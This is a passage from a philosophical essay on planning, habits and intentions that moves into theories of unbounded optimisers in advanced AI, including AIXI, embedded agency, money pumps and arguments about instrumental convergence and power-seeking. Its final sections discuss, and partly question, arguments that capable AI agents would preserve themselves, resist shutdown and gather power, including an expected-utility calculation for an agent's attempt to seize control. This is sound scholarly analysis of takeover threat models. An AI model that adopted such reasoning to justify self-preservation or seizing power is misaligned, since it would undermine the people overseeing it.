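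Habits can also make planning easier by narrowing the search. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (2024) points out that there are practically infinite ways to buy a battery. In its model, an agent with a new goal looks mainly for plans close to its habits and departs from them only as far as the goal requires. A person who needs a battery can start with the shops she already uses, though she may overlook a better one.

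However, a habit may continue after the plan calls for something different. A driver going to a friend's house may turn towards work by mistake because the two routes start out the same. She can safely let her mind wander until the routes divide, but she needs to pay attention there.

### If-then plans

One way to deal with such moments is to decide in advance what will prompt the action. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if X happens, then I will do Y" an implementation intention. For example, the driver might decide, "If I reach the roundabout, then I will take the second exit." This takes a single decision rather than the repetition that a habit needs, but the plan is meant to work like a habit, with the roundabout prompting the turn. If it covers only one journey, the plan is a detail filled in ahead of time, but it becomes a standing policy with a precise trigger when it covers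 every journey of that kind.

An early review of 94 tests found that if-then plans had an average benefit of *d* = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan did better on average by 0.65 standard deviations than people without one. With an effect of that size, the average person with a plan would do better than about 74% of people without one.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests. According to The Behavioral Scientist, the average effect was 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for changes in behaviour. An effect of 0.27 puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and the estimates depend on how one corrects for this. One correction left the overall average at 0.35, but another reduced it to 0.15, which puts the average planner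 ahead of about 56%.

The benefit is probably real, since even the lowest estimate's margin of error excluded zero, but it is much smaller than the early review suggested. According to Silicon Canals, the plans worked better when people put them in explicit if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated. Even a small benefit can be worthwhile for someone with limited attention, because the plan takes only seconds to make. But she has to know in advance which moment matters, and a driver who can predict exactly where her attention will lapse needs the plan less.

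### Whether acting from habit can be rational

One philosophical objection is that habits are not part of rational planning. Joseph Raz holds that people who act intentionally see some good in what they are doing. Owens imagines a man who eats sawdust because he craves it, although he expects neither enjoyment nor relief. A vitamin deficiency might explain his behaviour, but eating sawdust makes no sense as something he chose to do. A habit that persists after its outcome has become worthless looks rather similar.

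Owens replies that we should assess the habit instead of each act. His main example is Sarah, who meets an author at a party and admits she has read his book. He asks what she thought of a chapter that she disliked. The truth will hurt him and may damage her career, and it is too late to improve the book. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him, as tactfully as she can, that she had some reservations. She sees nothing to gain by telling him, but she isn't acting on reflex. She notices that she has a choice, and she would choose differently if she stopped believing that truthfulness was a good trait to have.

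The reply resembles Bratman's two-tier account of when to reconsider a plan, and it suits the courier's routines up to a point. Suppose that always starting behind the depot saves her three minutes of thought each morning, but on one morning in 50 roadworks there delay her by 40 minutes. Over 50 mornings she saves 150 minutes and loses 40, so the habit is a good one. She isn't irrational to follow it on the bad morning if she had no sign of the roadworks.

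But suppose she has seen the sign. Owens himself thinks the defence then fails for habits valuable only for their effects. Sarah can approve of telling a pointless truth because she values truthfulness for its own sake, whereas the courier values her routine only because it saves time, which it won't do today. The 110 minutes she gains overall don't depend on her driving into the roadworks this morning. She could argue that breaking a good habit once will weaken it. That would be a reason to keep to it, but she can weigh it against her other reasons, and it would have to outweigh the loss of 40 minutes.

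The reply also doesn't help with a habit that fails the assessment, like Sam's sugar. Many habits are never assessed, because a person has to notice a habit before she can judge it, and the less she needs to think about what she is doing, the less likely she is to notice it. The reply doesn't account for slips either. The driver who ends up on the road to work never chose that road, so the merits of her habit can't have been her reason for taking it. One can still assess how she divides her attention. If she lets her mind wander on every familiar drive and takes a wrong turn twice a year, the arrangement may well be worth keeping.

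## Whether an agent without limits would need plans

A courier who could work out the best route instantly would not need her habit of starting behind the depot, but it is less obvious that she would not need plans. One of Bratman's main reasons for deciding early is that deliberation takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) add that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. If deliberation takes no time, neither reason applies.

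According to Tenenbaum, the orthodox view before Bratman was that a rational agent chooses, on each occasion, the action that best satisfies her desires in light of her beliefs. Bratman objected that this view is incomplete for agents with limited resources. His objection leaves open whether the old view is right about agents without limits.

### The redundancy argument

The argument that such an agent has no use for plans has three premises:

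1. At every moment, the agent can find its best action without using any time or effort.
2. Which action is best depends on the agent's preferences and beliefs at that moment and on the state of the world. A past decision matters only if it has changed one of these.
3. If a past decision recommends the best action, the agent would have taken that action anyway. If it recommends a different one, the agent does worse by following it.

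The conclusion is that the agent gains nothing from having decided in advance, so intentions are only aids for agents with limits.

The courier's trip across the river fits the argument. She could decide in the morning to take the bridge if it is clear and the tunnel if it is jammed, or she could set off along the river road and decide when she gets there. Her expected utility is 7.6 either way.

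On this argument, she does not have to decide in advance what she will do later, but she does have to predict it, because the river road is worth 7.6 only if she will respond to what she sees there.

Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that, with certain provisos, a person cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do something while predicting whether she will do it. He concludes that no agent could be both fully rational and omniscient. An unbounded optimiser is not omniscient, since it may not know whether the bridge is jammed. But it can predict what it would do in each case, so perhaps it only calculates and never deliberates. That would hardly affect the redundancy argument, which concerns what the agent does and how well it fares.

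### Strategies in place of plans

Unlike the agent in the redundancy argument, who settles nothing in advance, the ideal agent in Roy's (2005) *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* settles everything in advance. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and its strategies are complete strategies in the sense used here. They even include instructions for situations that the strategy rules out. For example, a strategy in which the courier takes the ring road still includes what she would do at the river. Counted this way, she has eight strategies instead of five, because the ring road strategy has four versions.

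Roy argues that for an ideal agent, a strategy does everything a plan does. Both control what the agent will do. A limited agent leaves its plan partial because it can't work out every detail, but an ideal agent can, and it loses nothing by storing instructions it will never use. It doesn't need general intentions that it makes more specific later, because its strategy already includes every detail. The strategy is always consistent because it gives exactly one action for each situation. The agent doesn't need a plan to filter its options, because it has no later deliberation to simplify. It also never has a reason to reconsider, because it allowed for every possible piece of news before it started.

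This last step assumes that the agent has a complete list of what might happen, as well as unlimited computation. Homer's sailors lacked such a list when they left death on the Sirens' island out of their decision tree. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock (not the Pollack who built Tileworld) makes a related point about partial plans. Someone can plan to fly to Los Angeles before she knows the flight times, and choose a flight when she finds out. Leaving unimportant details open also makes her plan less likely to clash with later ones. An unbounded optimiser could instead choose a flight in advance for every possible timetable. But it could not prepare for a possibility missing from its list, so it too might have to leave something open.

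Roy thinks plans do matter for limited agents, because they help to create the decision problem. Suppose a couple could go to a football match or a concert, stay at home, visit a relative or do something else. They could also travel by tram or by bike, and wear a blue shirt or a red one. With 20 activities, two ways to travel and two shirts, there are 80 options. If they have already decided to go to either the match or the concert, eight remain. If they also leave the transport and the shirts for later, only two remain.

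Roy conjectures that plans usually keep the number of options manageable in one of two ways. A general plan, such as getting a PhD, rules out few options but lets the agent group many together, while a precise plan rules out more and leaves fewer to group. He also suggests that if two such simplifications leave equally complex problems, the more rational one is the one whose best remaining option is better.

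Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, turns the filter into a rule with one adjustable number, *p*. The agent considers an option only if it gives at least probability *p* of a result she intends. For example, if the courier intends to be home by six and sets *p* at 0.8, she drops a job that would get her home in time with probability 0.7, without checking what it pays. If *p* is zero, she drops nothing and maximises expected utility. An unbounded optimiser could always leave *p* at zero, because it can compare all its options without effort.

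### Coordination with other people

Decisions that involve other people are a harder test of the redundancy argument. Suppose the couple each get 2 if they both go to the football match, 1 if they both go to the concert and 0 if they go to different places. If she chooses first and he sees where she goes, he will follow her, so by backward induction she should choose football.

Now suppose they have to choose without seeing or hearing from each other. If he thinks she will go to the match with probability *q*, the match is worth 2*q* to him and the concert 1 − *q*, so he should go to the match if *q* is more than a third. She has the same problem, and even with unlimited computation, neither may be able to work out what the other will do. If each is sure the other will go to the concert, both will go there, and neither could do better by going to the match alone.

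Games like this, in which everyone prefers the same meeting place, are called Hi-Lo games. Roy's *Thinking before Acting* shows that people can coordinate in them by using what they know about each other's intentions. But these intentions don't have to resist reconsideration. In the couple's case, if she tells him she is going to the match and he believes her, he will go, which makes going best for her too. She could reconsider repeatedly on the way and reach the same answer. A local custom or a memory of where they met last time could work just as well. The couple need settled expectations. This is compatible with the second premise, because an intention can matter by changing what people believe.

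The case is different when the agent would later do better by breaking her word. Suppose a customer can pay the courier 8 in advance for a delivery that is worth 10 to him and costs her 3. Once she has the money, she does better by keeping it and staying at home, assuming no contract binds her and she has no reputation to protect. A customer who knows she always takes the best action at the time will not pay, and both get nothing. If she could commit in advance to delivering, and he knew it, she would make 5 and he would gain 2.

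More computing power does not help them, since it only makes it easier to foresee what she will do. The third premise is true at the moment when she must decide whether to deliver, but it leaves out what she could have gained earlier from being someone who would keep to her decision. The toxin puzzle depends on the same kind of gain. It is therefore too strong to conclude that an unlimited agent gains nothing by deciding in advance. She needs some way to bind herself, but it need not be an intention, since she could get the same benefit by leaving a deposit of more than 3 with a third person.

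Coordinating with her own later self is usually easier. If she leaves the van in one of two identical car parks, she must return to the same one in the evening, but she only has to remember where she left it and does not need a prior plan about where to go. An agent with a perfect memory and fixed preferences can work out what to do next from what it has already done.

### Ties and circular preferences

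An agent may also find two options equally good. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two piles of hay. Bratman notes that planning occasionally involves settling in advance on one of several equally attractive options. An unbounded optimiser could simply toss a coin. Once it has walked a few steps towards one pile, that pile is nearer and the options are no longer equal, so it doesn't need to remember the toss.

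Options the agent cannot compare are more troublesome. Sartre's young man could have adequate reason to leave his mother and adequate reason to return, yet come back to a worse life than the one he left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses how such options can lead to a series of decisions that serves a person's larger concerns badly.

He could avoid this by keeping a record of the options he has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them. He would need that record, but not necessarily an intention. Strictly speaking, he is not an unbounded optimiser, however fast he thinks, because an unbounded optimiser ranks all outcomes by utility and he has no complete ranking.

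The philosopher Warren Quinn described a more difficult case. A man wears a device that gives him pain, with a dial from 0 to 1,000. Each time he advances the dial by one, he gets $10,000, and he can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But at 1,000 he would be in agony and would gladly give back all the money to be at 0 again.

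White (2017) says that this self-torturer clearly should advance the dial a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad. But wherever he stops, he would rather be one setting further on. If he considers only the next setting each time, he ends up at setting 1,000.

Looking ahead helps, but it can make him stop at an odd setting. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings unless it is at least 300 above the lower. At 700, he foresees that going on would take him to 1,000, the end of the dial, so he stops. At 400, going on would take him to 700, so he should stop there too, and likewise at 100. Starting from 0, he therefore stops at 100. If the dial ended at 900, the same reasoning would keep him at 0. How much money he makes depends on where the dial ends, even though he will never get near that point.

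Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, as a resolute chooser would, even when he prefers to take a further step. White instead has him ask where he would stop under a sensible hypothetical plan. If this works, he may not need to have made a plan, because he can ask the question again at each setting. But White has to answer the objection that this solution to the puzzle is ad hoc.

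Someone who accepts the redundancy argument can reply that no utilities fit the self-torturer's preferences. Each setting from 1 to 1,000 would need a higher utility than the one before it, yet setting 1,000 would need a lower utility than setting 0. Roy's ideal agents cannot have circular preferences like these.

The man might also be wrong to ignore differences he cannot feel. If neighbouring settings were all equally painful, 1,000 would be no more painful than 0. Suppose that *n* steps bring money worth *n* to him and pain as bad as losing *n*²/400. The best setting is then 200, where he is 100 better off than at the start. At 1,000 he is 1,500 worse off than at the start. The step from 200 to 201 brings money worth 1 and extra pain as bad as losing 1.0025. He can't feel that this step makes him worse off, but he can calculate it, and then he needs no plan to stop.

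A defender of Quinn could answer that the man cares only about pain he can notice, so these numbers don't represent his preferences. In that case, plans are redundant only if an agent has both unlimited computation and preferences that aren't circular.

### Adding limits one at a time

These cases mix different kinds of limits. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, separates them by describing an idealised agent and gradually making it more like a person. At each stage, he asks which demands of rationality apply to intentions over time.

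The first agents are "frictionless deliberators", a phrase he takes from Bratman. They deliberate instantly with full information, and what they care about stays stable. But they can't do everything at once. Building a house still takes them months, and they have to lay the foundations before they build the roof.

Ferrero thinks that even these agents face one demand, which is that their present intentions must fit what they expect to do later. An agent who intends to build the house must believe that she will continue to approve of the project until it is finished, provided that she remains able to finish it. If she expects to lose interest before the roof is on, she should give up either that expectation or the intention. But she does not need to preserve her original decision. She could forget it every night and work out each morning that she should carry on building. Ferrero therefore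 accepts much of the redundancy argument.

At the next stage, deliberation takes time and effort, so the agent cannot keep repeating it. She needs a memory that preserves her intentions as summaries of past reasoning, even when she no longer remembers the reasons. This brings a second demand, that she keep an intention unless she adopts an equally well-supported alternative. The demand applies if she believes that her resources for deliberation are scarce, that she remembers the intention correctly and that it is still justified.

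If the courier had to repeat her reasoning to check whether her intention was still justified, it would defeat the purpose of having formed it. Ferrero says that she can usually ask instead whether she is in a better position to decide now than she was before. If she chose her route at breakfast with a map in front of her, and now has only a few seconds at a junction, she should probably stick to it. In practice, she may rely on a general sense that nothing important has changed, along with her habits of not reconsidering. Ferrero points out that the same demand applies to remembered beliefs, so it comes from the limits on thinking in general, not from planning in particular.

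Finally, Ferrero lets the agent's concerns change. Reminders and habits can carry her through small, temporary changes. But she may also expect to change so completely that she has to treat her future self as another person. Strong temptation falls between these two cases, and Ferrero leaves open whether it calls for further demands of rationality.

Bratman's principle is stricter than Ferrero's second demand. Under it, a person is irrational if she drops an intention while remaining confident throughout that her grounds adequately support it. Bratman and Ferrero disagree about cases where the options remain tied. Suppose the courier has chosen one of two equally good routes, and her preparations have not made it better than the other. Bratman's principle forbids her to switch, but Ferrero sees nothing irrational in switching. He grants that someone who often switches will waste time and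 effort, but thinks this supports a general policy of sticking to plans and does not make each switch irrational.

An agent with unlimited computation would lose no thinking time by switching plans, but it could still waste fuel. It would include the fuel in its calculations, so it would need no separate policy against switching. Bratman later appealed to the value of governing oneself over time. This argument is harder to dismiss, because an agent without limits could value this too. Ferrero replies that switching between equally good options need not threaten a person's self-governance.

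### Ranking plans and improving them

The question so far has been what plans could add, assuming there is a best course of action. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock questions whether the idea of a best plan makes sense for a realistic agent.

He first argues that agents should choose between plans instead of single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Each load is worth 10 on arrival, a trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once risks damaging the springs, at an expected cost of 5. Taking one load is worth 9 and taking both is worth 14, so the best single action is to take both. But two separate trips are worth 18. The decision tree already avoids this mistake, because the value it assigns to the first trip takes into account what the agent will do afterwards.

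Pollock objects mainly to ranking plans one by one. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. The delivery is worth 10, minus 2 for the trip to office 1 or 4 for the trip to office 2. The robot could also recharge its battery, which is worth 5.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 8 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 6 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge | 11 |
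| Deliver to office 1, then recharge | 13 |

An agent can nearly always improve a plan by adding an unrelated step, so if it should adopt a plan only when no rival is better, it will almost never adopt one. Suppose an agent can deliver to office 1 or office 2, and office 1 is obviously the better destination. Delivering to office 2 and recharging still has a higher expected value than only delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is better than that, and some longer plan that includes another useful job is better still.

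The defender of optimisation can reply that complete strategies don't have this problem, because they already cover everything the agent will ever do and nobody can extend them. The defender can also rank each partial plan by the best complete strategy that includes it. If recharging is the only other task, office 1 scores 13 and office 2 scores 11, which is the right order.

Pollock grants that ranking complete strategies is initially plausible, but says that no realistic agent could construct a complete strategy. With only 300 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations to cover. This is a serious objection to recommending the method for a planetary rover, but it does not show that an unbounded optimiser would lack a best strategy.

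People can sometimes find the best course of action without a complete strategy. In another of Pollock's examples, there are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button, and the player has 300 turns. Pressing a button costs $2, and she wins $100 if it removes the block. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and a greasy block comes off only one time in ten. Between turns, she can pay $1 to see which blocks remain. People quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. A first press gains 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average, while a second press on a block that didn't come off gains only $8. A complete strategy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of the player's knowledge.

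For most problems, Pollock recommends what he calls locally global planning. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan *M*, which may leave a great deal open. It then judges any change *C* by the difference it makes to the whole:

$$MEV(C,M)=EV(M\Delta C)-EV(M)$$

Here *M*Δ*C* is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if this difference, the marginal expected value, is positive. Suppose the robot starts with a plan worth 6, to deliver to office 2. Switching to office 1 adds 2, and recharging adds another 5. Delivering a second copy to office 2 would subtract 4, since only one office needs the document. Recharging would add less if the robot already planned to replace its battery that evening.

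Pollock's agent acts on the best plan it has found so far, but replaces it when it finds a better one. A satisficer who accepted anything worth at least 5 would instead keep the plan to deliver to office 2 even after thinking of office 1.

The agent still has to decide which changes to consider. If it has 20 separate plans, there are over a million combinations it could drop, not counting what it could add. But it can get stuck if it considers only small changes. In the truck example, replacing the combined trip with a trip for the gold alone lowers the value from 14 to 9. To reach 18, the agent has to drop the combined trip and add two separate trips in one change.

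Pollock tentatively suggests that the agent should assume that the values of its plans can be added together, then look for and repair cases where the plans interfere with each other. His rule does not specify how long to spend on this, so the agent still needs a way to decide when to look for improvements. An unbounded optimiser could consider every possible change at once. Its master plan would then become a complete strategy, as in Roy's account.

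### What remains without limits on computation

The table assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, stable and free of circles.

| Feature of planning | What it does for a limited agent | What remains when computation is free |
|---|---|---|
| Partiality | Saves the agent from working out details too early | Leaves room for possibilities missing from the agent's list. If the list is complete, nothing remains |
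| Filter | Leaves few enough options to compare | Nothing, because the agent can compare every option |
| Stability | Saves repeated deliberation and lets other people rely on the agent | The agent can still gain if others know that it keeps to its decisions |
| Sub-goals | Break a long search into shorter ones and protect finished work | The agent still passes through useful intermediate states, such as having enough fuel, but need not aim at them separately |
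| Habits | Free attention for other decisions | No saving of attention, though regular behaviour can still help others predict what the agent will do |

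## Unbounded optimisers in theories of advanced AI

Several influential theories of advanced AI describe an agent with unlimited computation. Such an agent's behaviour depends only on its goals and information, so theorists can prove things about it without knowing how anyone would build it. Some researchers use these theories to predict that very capable machines would resist shutdown and gather power. But every real machine has limited time and memory, so these predictions hold for real machines only if they do not depend on unlimited computation.

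### AIXI

The most general of these agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It tries to collect as much reward as it can by some final step *m*. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its choice at step *k* as

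$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each program *q* represents one possible environment, and *U* is the computer that runs it. The last sum covers only the programs that would produce a given series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. The rest of the formula is backward induction from step *m*, with these weights in place of probabilities.

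Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter has 80% of the total. Going left earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, going right earns 5 if the longer one is correct, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 1 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though it will probably get nothing. If it gets nothing, the longer program no longer fits and drops out of the sum.

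No computer can carry out this calculation with every program included. Some programs run for ever without producing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish.

Hutter also defined a time-bounded version, AIXItl. It runs programs at most *l* bits long, each for at most *t* steps of computation per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will go on to collect. AIXItl admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate this reward, and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

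Apart from the initial search for proofs, AIXItl's computation for each decision is proportional to *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and each program runs for one second, a single decision could take 4 × 10²² years. The limit *t* applies to each candidate program but not to the agent that runs them all. AIXItl is therefore far from bounded optimality, which requires the best program that a given machine can run.

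### What unlimited computation leaves unknown

Even an agent with unlimited computation has to learn what environment it is in, which sometimes requires trying actions that look worse. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether any agent can eventually do as well as one that knew its environment from the start. They considered all deterministic environments that a computer can simulate.

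An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its own behaviour shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to zero:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\mu(t)-V^\pi_\mu(t)\big]=0$$

Here *V*\* is the best value achievable from step *t* onwards in environment μ, and *V*^π is the value of the agent's policy π. The weak standard allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero.

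No agent that a computer can run meets even the weak standard. The proof is that, for any such agent, there is an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program. The environment uses this copy to compute the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never receives any reward, though a different agent could receive 1 at every step.

This trick fails against AIXI, because no computable environment can contain a copy of it. But Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring and can then permanently miss something better, contrary to Hutter's conjecture that it was weakly asymptotically optimal.

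No agent, computable or not, can meet the strong standard if a computer can calculate how the agent discounts future rewards. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent with two actions. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" gives nothing. To meet the standard, the agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches, since each stretch lowers its value by a fixed amount. But in another environment, a long enough stretch of "down" leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, so choosing "down" from now on has a value of at least 3/4. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it keeps choosing the reward of 1/2.

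How long the agent must explore depends on how far ahead it looks. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, then at any time a quarter of the total weight on future rewards falls within the next 29 steps. For constant-rate discounting like this, Lattimore and Hutter designed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, though no computer could run it.

Suppose the reward at step *k* has weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). At any step, half the remaining weight lies in the period just ahead that is as long as the agent's life so far. At step 1,000 the agent would have to explore until about step 2,000, and at step one million until about step two million. Exploration on this scale takes up a fixed share of its life, so no agent can meet even the weak standard.

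Neither standard penalises an agent for falling into a trap, because once the agent reaches a state it cannot leave or improve, anything it does there is optimal. Both standards also require success in every environment, including one designed to make that particular agent fail. Bounded optimality avoids this second problem by giving each environment a probability, but someone has to choose the probabilities.

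### An agent inside its world

AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a video game player named Alexei. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and has a mind large enough to hold every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she wants to change. Her mind is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold even one fully detailed model of it. She can alter herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. If copies of her exist elsewhere, it is unclear whether she should think of herself as choosing for them too.

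Unlike AIXI, whose list of environments is supposed to include the true one, Emmy cannot have a complete model of the world, because her brain is only a part of it. Like Savage's decision-maker, she has to reason about a small world and may choose a bad one. A faster brain would let her use more detailed models, but they would still be incomplete.

An agent's knowledge of its own choices can also make expected utility undefined. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected utility of taking the $10 divides zero by zero.

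An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong even without such certainty. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of what it would get from each action. If it finds a proof that taking $5 yields more than taking $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The mistake arises as follows:

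1. If the program can prove *P*, a long enough search will find the proof, and the program will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It does not take the $10, and in standard logic any "if" statement with a false first part is true. So the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. The program can therefore prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
5. A result called Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So the program proves *P* and takes the $5.

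A longer search makes this mistake more likely. The obvious fix is to let the agent consider what would happen if it took an action that it can prove it won't take, but Demski and Garrabrant consider how to do this an open problem. People usually take the $10 without difficulty, so the example counts against one way of formalising choice and does not show that agents who are part of their world must choose badly.

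Demski and Garrabrant also describe a case in which a sub-goal displaces the goal it serves. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a second agent whose only aim is to make money. The second agent might propose plans that make a great deal of money but destroy the world. It has no further goal to check its plans against, whereas the courier who rings once and leaves can notice that her customers are not getting their parcels.

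### The argument from exploitation

Nobody can build AIXI, but some people still expect real machines to resemble an unbounded optimiser. One common argument for this is that any other agent will lose money to anyone who notices its inconsistencies.

Suppose the courier prefers a blue van to a red one, a white van to a blue one, and a red van to a white one, and would pay more than $1 for each swap. She starts with the red van. She pays a dealer $1 to swap it for the blue van, another $1 to swap the blue van for the white one, and another $1 to swap the white van for the red one. She now has the van she started with and is $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

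Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, outlines a version of an argument he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky that any sufficiently optimised agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. According to this argument, agents that do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, and optimisation processes such as training penalise these losses and so eliminate the behaviour that causes them. Tarsney himself assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of this argument for it.

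Looking ahead protects the courier in some cases. If the dealer leaves as soon as she refuses an offer, she can see that accepting the white van will lead her back to the red one, so she stops at the blue van, having paid $1 for something she prefers. But her circular preferences still lose her money if a more persistent dealer makes three offers whether or not she refuses. She will accept the last offer whatever van she has. On the second visit, she therefore expects to end up one van further round the circle if she refuses and two further round if she accepts. She prefers the second outcome, so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept on the first visit, so she takes all three offers and loses $3.

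Gaps in preferences are less of a problem. Sartre's young man could avoid exploitation by keeping track of the options he had given up, without ranking them all. So the risk of exploitation does not show that an agent must have a complete utility function.

Avoiding exploitation also takes computation. To be sure that none of its preferences conflict, an agent with 1,000 options has to compare 499,500 pairs. At one minute per pair, this would take 347 days without a break. A courier with three vans could instead adopt a rule never to pay for a van she has already given up. The persistent dealer would then get only $2 from her. The rule needs little memory and works even though her preferences remain circular.

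Savage's puzzle about π gives a clearer case. Suppose she considers every value of a remote digit equally likely and pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is 7. The seller has computed the digit and knows that it is 3. She is certain to lose in the same sense as in the money pump, since the digit could not have been 7. To avoid this by her own reasoning she would have to compute the digit herself, and if that takes 50 cents' worth of effort, she does better to accept the loss. (She could also refuse to bet on π with strangers.)

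Training is therefore likely to remove inconsistencies that come up often and cause large losses, but it creates no pressure to remove those that never come up, or that take more computation to correct than the losses justify. The argument supports the prediction that capable agents will be hard to exploit in familiar ways, which is weaker than predicting that they will maximise expected utility in every situation.

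### Power as a means to most ends

What an unbounded optimiser does depends on its goals, but Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some predictions are possible without knowing them. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some qualifications, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One of his examples is self-preservation, since, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. His other examples are agents keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

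Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something's being useful to have doesn't make it rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire resources or improve its mind first, since that would delay the milk.

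To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires he draws at random from all possible desires. He asks whether she is more likely to choose a given act than chance would predict, meaning with a probability above 1/*n* when she has *n* acts to choose from. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so any bias has to come from a larger proportion of desires favouring one act than the other.

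He finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. Small examples show how the first and third tendencies can arise. If she can choose A, B or a coin toss between them, the toss is never better than whichever of A and B she prefers. If one door leads to a single outcome and another lets her choose among three, her favourite of the four is behind the second door three times in four.

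Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or a better mind. He starts with one-off decisions because they are easier to explain, then extends the results to sequences of decisions. This is his reply to critics who might object that one-off decisions miss the point, because the instrumental convergence thesis is about getting into a better position for later. Even where there is a bias, it may be too small to make an act likely. An act with a probability of 0.3 on a menu of five is above the 0.2 expected by chance, but the agent will still probably do something else.

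Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favour power. Earlier theorems about power-seeking came mostly from reinforcement learning and assumed rewards that add up over time, or a particular kind of environment. Tarsney considers any finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. He draws the agent's utility function from a probability distribution in which swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely the function is, and no region of possible utilities has probability zero. He proposes several definitions of power and shows that power under each definition is a convergent instrumental goal, though to different degrees.

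He also proves that no such goal can rank all of an agent's options. For example, a faster van gives the courier more power over long trips, while a key to the tunnel gives her more over trips across the river. Without knowing where she wants to go, nobody can say which gives her more power overall. Observers who know nothing about a machine's goals may therefore be unable to use the fact that most goals favour power.

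The prediction is stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Suppose an attempt to take control has a 0.9 probability of success. Success lets the agent bring about whatever it likes best, with a utility of 1, and failure leaves it with the worst outcome, with a utility of 0. The attempt then has an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent will hold back only if it expects at least 0.9 without trying. If the probability of success is 0.3, an agent with a moderately good alternative will not try. This calculation also answers Gallow's point about billionaires, because it includes the risk of failure.

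Tarsney's agent evaluates each branch of the tree by the best strategy available from there, regardless of its own past choices. It is the agent of the redundancy argument, which has no use for intentions and deliberates without effort. Gallow points out that having more options can be a disadvantage once deliberation takes effort. If examining an option uses up 0.01 units of value, an agent that must examine 50 extra options loses 0.5 units, which may be more than it gains from the best of them.

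### The timing problem

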